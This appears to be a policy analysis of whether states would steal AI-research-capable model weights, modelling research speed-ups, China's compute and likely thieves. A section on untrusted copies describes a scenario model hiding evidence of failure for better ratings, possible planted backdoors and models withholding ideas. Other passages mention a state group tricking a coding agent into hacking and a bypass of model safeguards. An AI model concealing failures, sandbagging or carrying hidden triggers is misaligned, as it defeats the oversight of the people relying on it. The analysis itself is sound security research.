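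The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this, according to the Indian Express, was that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

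METR acknowledges that the estimate is fragile. Infobae reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. It also reports that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

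Public data gave little sign of an acceleration. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi attributes this partly to the absence of internal models from public data. Released models alone could suggest one step up at Anthropic's Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that account no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included.

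The estimates suggest that AI research is accelerating gradually rather than in a sudden jump. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's documentation then put the speed-up at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR later estimated it at 1.9. Some of this rise may come from better data rather than faster research. A jump could still come later. Noahpinion cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for models to become good at it as suddenly as they did at mathematics.

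METR's figure describes overall progress, so it has to be converted into a progress multiplier, which measures the speed of algorithmic research alone. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times what it was. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic research must be running about 2.6 times as fast, since 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 = 1.8. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.5 at the bottom of METR's range and 4.2 at the top. A thief with a six-month lag and no help from its own models would therefore gain anywhere from 3 to 19 months of ordinary progress. Any real competitor has models that give it some help, so its gain would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

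### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research and then speed it up no further, in which case stealing the weights would bring a large gain but not a compounding one. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in researchers, compute or other outside inputs.

One test of whether AI progress can sustain its pace without more staff or chips uses Epoch AI's index. On past trends, algorithmic efficiency has to rise by about 15 per cent to add one point to the score, and efficiency has grown about as fast as the inputs to research. Each new point must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive for the next point to arrive at least as quickly. If it adds less, progress slows unless the developer hires more people or buys more chips.

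Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return at 9 per cent a point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09 a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual return may be lower still.

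Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a less than twofold increase would be enough. Much of this disagreement may be about how far to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. If the true gain over those 16 points were between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of 4, Cunningham and colleagues' method would also imply that the loop had to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

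Both estimates are averages over a period when the return was probably rising, so the return on the newest models could be higher. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these polls very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. But if the doubling were real, it would meet the 15 per cent threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart.

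Even an acceleration that passes the threshold might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model development that are easy to check, then progress stalls on the rest. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 per cent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, adds that running more copies of a model in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. IFP raises the possibility that fully automated research would only keep progress on its current trend. METR, however, saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following twelve months, though it was not confident of this.

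The evidence for a speed-up inside at least one developer is therefore much better than the evidence that it leads to further speed-ups. Even a temporary speed-up would make the weights worth stealing. It would also make the timing of a theft matter more, because a thief who got the model after the easy improvements ran out would miss most of the benefit.

### What a state believes the weights are worth

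A state decides whether to steal a model based on what it believes the model can do, and it has few ways to check. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies. A foreign government without a source inside a developer has to rely largely on what the developer chooses to publish.

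Such claims reach foreign readers quickly. Anthropic published its automation index on 17 September, and by 7:19 the next morning, Chinese time, the technology site IT之家 had reported the 26 per cent figure (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The article also explained that Claude had done the grading and that no measured work was fully autonomous, so a careful reader in Beijing had much the same information as one in Washington. But someone reading quickly could easily mistake the 26 per cent, or the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, for a measure of how much faster the company's research had become.

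Specialists also changed their views because of evidence they could not inspect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes how the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano shortened their AI timelines after METR's report. Intelligence analysts might well do the same.

Secrecy can also raise the perceived value. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions, partly on the grounds that the details could show others how to go faster. A foreign intelligence service can infer that Anthropic has something that would speed up a competitor. But McCandlish seems to be describing algorithmic insights more than weights, so his remarks may encourage theft of the company's methods as much as theft of its models.

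People can also believe that research-capable weights are valuable well before there is evidence for it. *AI 2027* and The Cipher Brief's article both appeared before October 2025, the point from which METR measures Anthropic's acceleration. Both are American and don't show what any foreign government thought, but a foreign official who took them literally would have had a reason to want such a model before anyone had measured much of a speed-up.

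States could also underestimate the value. A government that relied on public benchmarks in August 2026 would have seen no acceleration and could have dismissed Anthropic's statements as marketing from a company preparing to sell shares. No public evidence shows how intelligence officials have judged these claims.

A state can find the weights attractive without being convinced that the model would greatly speed up its research. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that the model's multiplier is only 1.3 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 3, and that the state has a six-month lag and no help from its own models. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 3.8 months of ordinary progress, and more than 60 per cent of that comes from the less likely multiplier of 3.

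## What a thief needs besides the weights

A developer has the chips to run many copies of its model and test the copies' ideas, as well as the researchers, data and software it has built up around the model. A thief who steals only the weights gets none of these, but *AI 2027* assumes that the thief would still get almost all of the model's speed-up to AI research.

### How a shortage of chips cuts the gain

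A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much the chips matter. Suppose research speed depends equally on research labour and on the compute available for experiments:

speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If research speed is the square root of labour times experiment compute, doubling one input raises speed by 41 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. Suppose the leader starts with one unit of labour, its human staff, and one unit of compute. If its AI adds eight units of labour, it has nine, and its research speed triples, because √(9 × 1) = 3.

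Suppose a thief has the same staff but only a tenth of the leader's compute for running AI. The same model adds 0.8 units of labour to the staff's one, for a total of 1.8. Since √1.8 ≈ 1.34, the thief's research is only 34 per cent faster than it would be without AI. If it would otherwise have had no help from AI for six months, that speed-up gains it about two months of ordinary progress. With as much compute as the leader, it would triple its speed and gain 12 months.

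The theft speeds up the thief's research by 34 per cent however much experiment compute the thief has, as long as the theft leaves that amount unchanged. But the thief's compute also affects how far it trails the leader. If the thief has a tenth of the leader's experiment compute, the leader would be 3.2 times as fast as the thief even if neither used AI. Once the leader uses its model, it is 9.5 times as fast, and the theft reduces this only to 7.1 times. The thief would keep falling behind, though somewhat more slowly.

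The formula treats AI and human labour as interchangeable. It also gives labour and experiments equal weight for convenience; nobody has measured the true weights. If labour had an exponent of a quarter and experiments three quarters, the leader would work 73 per cent faster and the thief 16 per cent faster. The formula also assumes that ten times as many copies do ten times as much useful work, which probably overstates the leader's advantage. If useful work grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the thief would get 2.5 units of AI labour instead of 0.8 and work 88 per cent faster.

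### Finding more chips, or needing fewer

A state that badly wanted the speed-up could take chips from other work. The table shows the effect. The row on diverted experiment chips assumes that the thief starts with equal compute for running AI and for experiments.

| Case | AI labour | Experiment compute, compared with before | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
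| Thief with a tenth of the leader's compute for running AI | 0.8 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Thief doubles that compute with chips from outside research | 1.6 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Thief raises it fivefold with chips from outside research | 4 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Thief moves half its experiment chips to running AI | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Model becomes three times cheaper to run | 2.4 | 1 | 1.84 |
| Model becomes ten times cheaper to run | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |

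A thief gains a great deal by running the stolen model on chips that had been serving customers. Taking chips from experiments can slow its research, because it then has more ideas than it can test. If all its chips could otherwise have run experiments, using half of them to run the stolen model would make its research about 5 per cent slower than using none, and even the best split would make it only 3 per cent faster. By the same calculation, the leader, with ten times as many chips for the same number of staff, would more than double its speed.

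That comparison slightly understates the gain from theft, since most competitors already use compute to run their own models and can run the stolen one instead. If the thief's own model did half as much work per chip as the stolen one, the swap would raise the thief's research speed from 1.18 to 1.34 times its unaided level, a gain of 13 per cent without extra chips.

Lower running costs would make a stolen model more useful to the thief, but wouldn't help it catch up if the leader's costs fell as much. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much to run. If a stolen model became that cheap without losing research ability, the thief would get the full eight units of AI labour and work three times as fast as it would without AI. If the leader could run its own model just as cheaply, it would have 80 units and work nine times as fast as without AI. The leader's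 speed-up would then be 3 times the thief's, compared with 2.2 times before.

Better chips can also lower running costs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw power could run about 1.8 times as many agents. These gains probably go mostly to those who can get the newest chips, which China can't buy freely.

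### How much compute China has

Estimates made in 2026 of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 per cent, largely because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States.

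ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use, in total, the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. A separate estimate, based on what China's models would need for training and use, gave nearly the same number. Over a third of the 2.8 million is rented abroad, and this is the least certain part. Smuggled chips are also hard to count. ChinaTalk's median estimate is about 450,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

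*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumes that China has 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. This is close to some of these estimates, but it is not a measurement.

A country's share of the world's AI compute is also a poor guide to how much one research project can use. Epoch AI points out that other companies hold much of the world's AI compute, so frontier developers don't use it. The formula depends on the thief's compute relative to the developer's. Suppose the leading developer uses 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, and a state with another 10 per cent pools half of it in one project, as China nearly does in *AI 2027*. The project then has half the leader's compute, so the stolen model gives it four units of AI labour and makes it 2.24 times as fast as it would be without AI. The 34 per cent figure applies better to a single company that receives a stolen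 model than to a government that reorganises its industry around one.

The chips China has are also better suited to running models than to training them. A chip producing text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so its memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power but fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s by the usual measure. If each H20 counted as one H100 for running models, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million, though some other countries' totals would rise too.

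Copies of a model can also run at many separate sites, but training a large model usually needs a great many chips working closely together. China has more trouble bringing that many chips together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. So a Chinese thief might be able to run a stolen model at many sites but struggle to train its successor.

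### Chip supply in late 2026

China's own production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of the compute that Nvidia will ship. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's best chip compares better with Nvidia's for running models. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia chip, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

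Imports became less certain in November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Washington had allowed sales of these chips, which are two generations behind Nvidia's best, since early in the year.

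Two days after Nvidia's announcement, a US rule against remote access took effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit is about 750 H100s, and adds that operators already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according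 to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

If the rule worked perfectly, and Washington granted no licences, China could lose most of the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks it rents abroad. That would hurt its AI industry more than it would hurt a thief. An intelligence service would probably hesitate to load stolen weights onto machines that a foreign company runs, so it may never have counted on these chips to run them. It could still find fewer chips available at home, as Chinese companies moved their ordinary work back onto them.

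Beijing also has access to chips that it has chosen not to use. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. China has restricted these imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for China. A government with a stolen research model to run might decide to let them in.

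### Staff, data and tools

A shortage of researchers matters less than a shortage of chips, at least in the formula. Dean estimated that the leading American developer had about 1,000 employees in 2024 and its leading Chinese competitor about 200. If a thief has a fifth of the leader's staff, adding 0.8 units of AI labour to its 0.2 units of human labour makes its research 2.24 times as fast, compared with 1.34 times for a thief with a full staff. The gain is larger because the smaller thief starts with less labour, but the theft only brings it up to the speed that a full staff would reach without AI.

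This would fail if every copy needed human supervision and the thief had too few people to do it. But if 1 unit of the leader's staff can direct 8 units of AI labour, the thief's 0.2 units of staff could direct 1.6, twice what its chips can supply.

The quality of the staff may matter more. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists at deciding which ones are worth running. A thief would need good researchers to make those decisions, especially if it had few chips to run experiments on.

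Training data matters little if the thief only runs the stolen model, but a great deal if it tries to train a better one. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks, and it also has its models produce and filter training data. A thief could use the stolen model to produce data in the same way, but it would have to pay for its own recordings or steal them separately.

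The developer's tools include the software that lets a model write code, start experiments and read the results. A capable model could help the thief rebuild much of this software. Moving the model to different chips may be harder. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. These obstacles would mostly delay the thief rather than limit it permanently.

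### Algorithmic insights, and why they are harder to guard

Better methods can make up for missing chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. The comparison needs care because DeepSeek's published cost covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

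Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights off laptops, as RAND's second level of weight security requires, but it can't do the same with ideas that its researchers use every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for example, is among the field's most important insights, and it is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

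The study's 20 experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers of every grade. The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each employee knows only part of what the developer knows. At the highest level, this could require isolated buildings, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site. It would also slow research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts didn't dispute that strong protection would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified them.

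The formula suggests that a state would still benefit from stealing the weights, even though insights are easier to steal. Suppose a stolen insight lets the thief get three times as much from each experiment chip. The insight alone would make research √3 ≈ 1.73 times as fast, compared with 1.34 times from stealing the model alone. Stealing both would make it √(1.8 × 3) ≈ 2.32 times as fast. If other stolen methods also cut the compute needed to run the model to a third, research would be about 3.2 times as fast. So a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute for running AI could get the same multiplier as the leader, but only by stealing methods as well as the model.

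In this respect, weights and insights make each other more useful, but each can also partly replace the other. A thief with a research model could rediscover the leader's methods instead of stealing them. If those methods represented a year of progress at normal speed, rediscovering them would take four months at three times that speed, but nine months at 1.34 times. Weights therefore substitute well for insights only if the thief has plenty of chips. A thief with the insights could also train its own model instead of stealing one, but that takes time and a lot of compute.

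Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them, while some may stay valuable for years. A thief with a model that can do research has less reason to steal the short-lived insights, since it would soon find them itself.

The balance could shift towards weights as AI does more of the research. Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have access to important recent insights through 2026. The number would then fall to about 200, and to about 100 by the end of 2027, because automation would let the company restrict what its employees know. If he is right, insights will become harder to steal from people, and models will do more of the work that produces them.

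### Methods that the model has absorbed

Some of the developer's methods may already be in the weights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. For example, the Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of Chinese models that anyone can download. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Identifying the chips falls far short of recovering a training method, but it shows that weights can carry traces of how a developer made them.

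A thief could also ask the model what it knows, which Banerjee thought would work only if the developer had trained it on internal documents. Such training seems more likely for a model meant to do research than for an ordinary one, because the developer wants it to work well with the company's own code and experiments, and records of past research are obvious training data. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain optimises Agent-1 for AI research tasks and trains Agent-2 on data that the previous day's version produced. A model trained on its developer's research might apply the developer's methods when writing training code for a thief, even if the thief never asked about them.

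A developer can let a model use its secrets without training the model on them. It can show the model the relevant documents during each task, which leaves nothing from them in the weights. A model's memory is also unreliable, so it might describe a plausible method that its developer tried and rejected. The thief would have to test such claims with experiments, which use up the compute it is short of. It is unclear how much of their developers' secrets current frontier models have absorbed, and the amount may differ a lot between developers.

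If a model did hold many of its developer's methods, stealing it would give the thief both research labour and some of the insights that make that labour more productive. In the formula, those insights would raise the figure from 1.34 to something closer to 2.32. Developers therefore have a reason to consider what goes into a research model's training data as well as who can access its weights.

### A copy that stops improving

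A stolen model lacks any improvements the leader makes after the theft. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights daily, so any copy is slightly out of date within a day.

A stolen copy doesn't improve as the leader's models do, but this sets the thief back less than one might expect. Suppose the leader's multiplier is 3 at the time of the theft and rises by 1 a year, while a thief with equal resources stays at 3. Over the next six months, the leader makes 19.5 months of ordinary progress and the thief makes 18, a difference of 1.5 months. Having too few chips would slow the thief far more. At a multiplier of 1.34, it would make only about 8 months of progress in the same period.

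The loss would be larger if the leader improved quickly. If its multiplier rose steadily from 3 to 6 in those six months, it would make 27 months of progress, and the thief would fall nine months further behind. To stay level with the leader, the thief would then need to steal again or improve its copy. It could train the copy further, but missing data and insights would slow it down most at that stage.

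A stolen model stays useful for as long as it is better than the thief's own models, however much better the leader's newest models are.

### A copy that the thief can't fully trust

The thief also can't be sure that the model will follow instructions, and even the developer may not know. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can write down how Agent-1 should behave and train it accordingly, but can't check whether the training worked. In a few staged tests, to get better ratings, Agent-1 hides evidence that it failed at a task. A thief would inherit such problems without the training records or the staff who know how the model tends to behave.

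The thief might also suspect a trap. A developer that can train a model to respond in a hidden way to a secret phrase might also be able to train it to do subtly worse research when running on unfamiliar machines. The thief couldn't rule this out by inspecting the weights, since researchers can't yet determine a model's goals from them.

Experiments give the thief some protection because they can expose bad advice from the stolen model. If a suggested training method produces a better model in the thief's own tests, the reason for the suggestion matters little. The developer relies on the same model, so a flaw that damaged all research would damage the developer's too. Only a flaw that stayed hidden from the developer, or that the developer planted deliberately, would harm the thief but not the developer.

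If half of the thief's AI labour went into checking the other half, its useful AI labour would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 units and its speed-up from 34 to 18 per cent. Some flaws would still be hard to catch. A model that withheld its best ideas would look merely less capable than the thief had hoped. A thief that trained a new model on the copy's outputs could also pass on a fault without noticing.

A state could accept these risks while its own researchers read the code and judged the results. The risks would become more serious if it let the model run most of the research, because fewer people would be able to notice that something was wrong. Giving the model that much of the work would also speed up research the most, so the state would have to trust the model most to get the full benefit of stealing it.

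## Which states would try

A state has reason to steal a frontier model only if it can both carry out the theft and use the copy. A well-guarded developer should be able to keep out anyone below OC4 on RAND's scale of attacker capability, the level of leading state-sponsored groups, unless an insider helps. A state needs a modest number of chips to use the copy for planning cyberattacks or analysing intelligence in secret, but to speed up AI research it needs many more, along with researchers and a programme worth speeding up.

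### Four groups of states

The square-root formula for research speed gives a rough idea of how much the research gain would differ between states. Suppose three states would each need six months to get an equal model without stealing. Their progress is measured in months of the leading developer's work without AI. One is a large power with as many researchers as the leader and half its compute. The stolen model adds four units of AI labour to its one unit of human labour, which raises its speed from √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71 to √(5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.58. Over six months, it gains 5.2 extra months of progress.

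A rich state with a tenth of the leader's compute and a twentieth of its researchers would gain 0.85 months, if each of its researchers could direct as much AI labour as each of the leader's. A state with the same number of researchers but a hundredth of the leader's compute would gain 0.08 months, or about two and a half days. These figures are too high, because each state could already get some help from free models.

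| What the state has | Examples | Research gain in six months | Other reasons to want the copy | How much research ability raises the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI programme and strong intelligence services | China; the United States, if it fell behind | 5.2 months | Cyber operations, intelligence analysis | Much |
| Compute or money, but weaker services | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | 0.85 months | Independence from foreign suppliers | Somewhat, but it would probably have to buy the copy |
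| Strong services, but little compute | Russia | 2.5 days | Cyber operations, resale | Little |
| Neither | Most states | Close to none | Few that a free model wouldn't serve | Not at all |

### China and the United States

China is the clearest candidate. It has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute and several developers a few months behind the frontier. Most public claims about its ability to steal come from officials of a rival, the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes FBI Director Wray's testimony that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber agents and analysts by at least 50 to 1, even if all the bureau's cyber staff worked only on China. Wray's estimate doesn't measure how many of those hackers could get into a frontier developer.

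A better indication comes from a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, including technology companies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign suggests that the group is ambitious and willing to target American technology companies, but it does not suggest that the group could defeat a developer's best defences.

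Using the copy would also require cooperation inside China. An intelligence service doesn't train models, so it would have to pass the weights to people who do. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government merges the country's best researchers into one collective, where they share insights, data and compute. In reality, China's leading developers are competing companies. A company that accepted stolen weights would risk foreign sanctions, and any model it built from them and published might reveal the theft. China would gain the most from a theft if it ran the work in a closed state project, but setting one up would be a major political decision.

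The United States has strong intelligence services and most of the world's AI compute, but little reason to steal while its own developers lead and it can download the best Chinese models for free. However, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models. If a Chinese developer moved ahead and kept its best research model to itself, stealing that model would be as attractive to Washington as stealing an American one is to Beijing now.

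### Russia

In *AI 2027*, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, the model that triples its developer's research speed. It fails because it waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places. Its spies routinely steal algorithmic insights from American companies, but Russia has little use for them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

The failure in the scenario is invented, but the point about insights is sound. A state with a strong AI programme and few chips may gain more from stolen methods than from a stolen model. A state without such a programme would gain more from the model, because it can run a model but has nothing to apply the methods to.

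Russia would want the model mainly for cyber operations. Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and its owner can run thousands of copies in parallel. OpenBrain later runs 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3. A state with a hundredth of the compute could run about 2,000, which would contribute little to frontier research but would make a very large team of hackers.

Hacking ability and AI research ability also tend to develop together. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that training Agent-1 to write code and browse the web on its own also makes it a good hacker. If that is right, the weights of models that can do AI research will attract Russia as well as China, but Russia will want them mainly for hacking. It would want a model that hacked equally well but was useless for research almost as much.

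### Allies and middle powers

Most American allies can pay for American models, so they have little reason to steal one unless they expect to lose access. Losing access became a more realistic fear in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for the more specialised model. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

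Woodward and Rogoyski published their paper as a draft, without peer review. For these events they rely mainly on a law firm's bulletin and an article from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. The bulletin's title mentions both the new controls and the release to trusted partners, which supports the outline of their account. The government's motive is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards and exposed their full cyber capabilities.

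An ally might want a stolen copy as insurance against another such order. For most purposes an open-weight model, which an ally can keep legally, would be enough, but it would be a weaker substitute in cyber operations. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. So a stolen copy would have some value for testing and defending an ally's networks, but that value has little to do with AI research.

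When allies have feared losing access to an American technology, they have built their own. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation, where Europe paid for Galileo because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Frontier AI is much harder to duplicate. They estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI, and conclude that no other state is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 AI processors each, which together would have fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single American site.

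Stealing a model would make an ally independent only until the copy went out of date. If Washington found out, the ally could lose the access it had been trying to protect. The June exemptions showed that the United States can restore access to some partners and not others, which gives allies a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

A model's ability to do research matters more to states with money and chips but few researchers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Saudi Arabia plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that money alone can't buy the accumulated know-how of the frontier developers, and a model that can do research could make up for some of the missing researchers. In the example of the rich state, the model triples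 the state's research speed, from 7 to 21 per cent of the leader's unaided speed.

But the chips in the Emirates are largely American and come with American conditions. Running stolen American weights on them would put the whole investment at risk. These states also have weaker intelligence services than China or Russia, so they would probably need someone else to steal the weights.

### Stealing to sell, trade or bargain

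Russia and a rich Gulf state each have part of what a successful theft needs, so one could steal the model and sell it to the other. Banerjee's doubt that buyers would gain much from stolen weights is weaker for a model that can do AI research. In the example, a state with few chips gains two and a half days of research progress from the stolen model, while a large power gains 5.2 months, more than 60 times as much, so a wide range of prices would suit both buyer and seller.

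A state short of chips might trade the weights for chips, weapons or diplomatic support instead of money. The natural buyer for a research model is China, which might buy one if another country's intelligence service had access that its own lacked. Both sides would need to move quickly. If the buyer would have had an equal model in six months anyway, a sale that took three months would halve its gain, to 2.6 months. The seller could prove it had the model by letting the buyer query it, but the buyer would still have to trust that the file was complete and that no one else had bought a copy.

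Weights are less useful for blackmail. A thief can't meaningfully return them, because the victim can't check that the thief has deleted every copy. The thief could instead threaten to give the model to the victim's strongest competitor. This threat would be much more serious if the model could do research, since the competitor might use it to catch up. The victim would find it hard to believe a promise to keep the weights private, although the thief would only have to keep that promise until the competitor had an equally good model. Making the threat would also reveal the theft, which might harm the thief more than the blackmail could benefit it.

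### A narrower field and a wider one

Research ability can concentrate the incentive to steal in a few states. If a model were outstanding only at AI research, China would want it badly and a few rich states might buy it, but most intelligence services would have no use for it. By contrast, a model outstanding at hacking would interest almost any service with a few thousand chips.

Real frontier models combine the two skills, so improvements in both make the weights more valuable to every state, but especially to those with large research programmes. More states may also become interested when developers or governments hold a model back, because those that want it for cyber operations then have more reason to steal it, even if they do no AI research.

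AI may also let more states attempt a theft. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that it is quickly lowering the cost of each sophisticated intrusion attempt, because one model can do work that used to need a team of experienced operators. But the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. They don't show that a weak intelligence service could use AI to break into a developer that had fixed those weaknesses, and frontier developers ought to be among the first to fix them.

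### Companies and insiders as suppliers

A state can also get stolen technology from people outside its own intelligence services. In January 2025, the United States sanctioned a Sichuan cybersecurity company for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecommunications and internet providers, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. That March, it sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker it accused of selling data from sensitive American networks, according to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025). These are accusations by one government, but they describe a market in which private suppliers take some of the risk and sell what they find.

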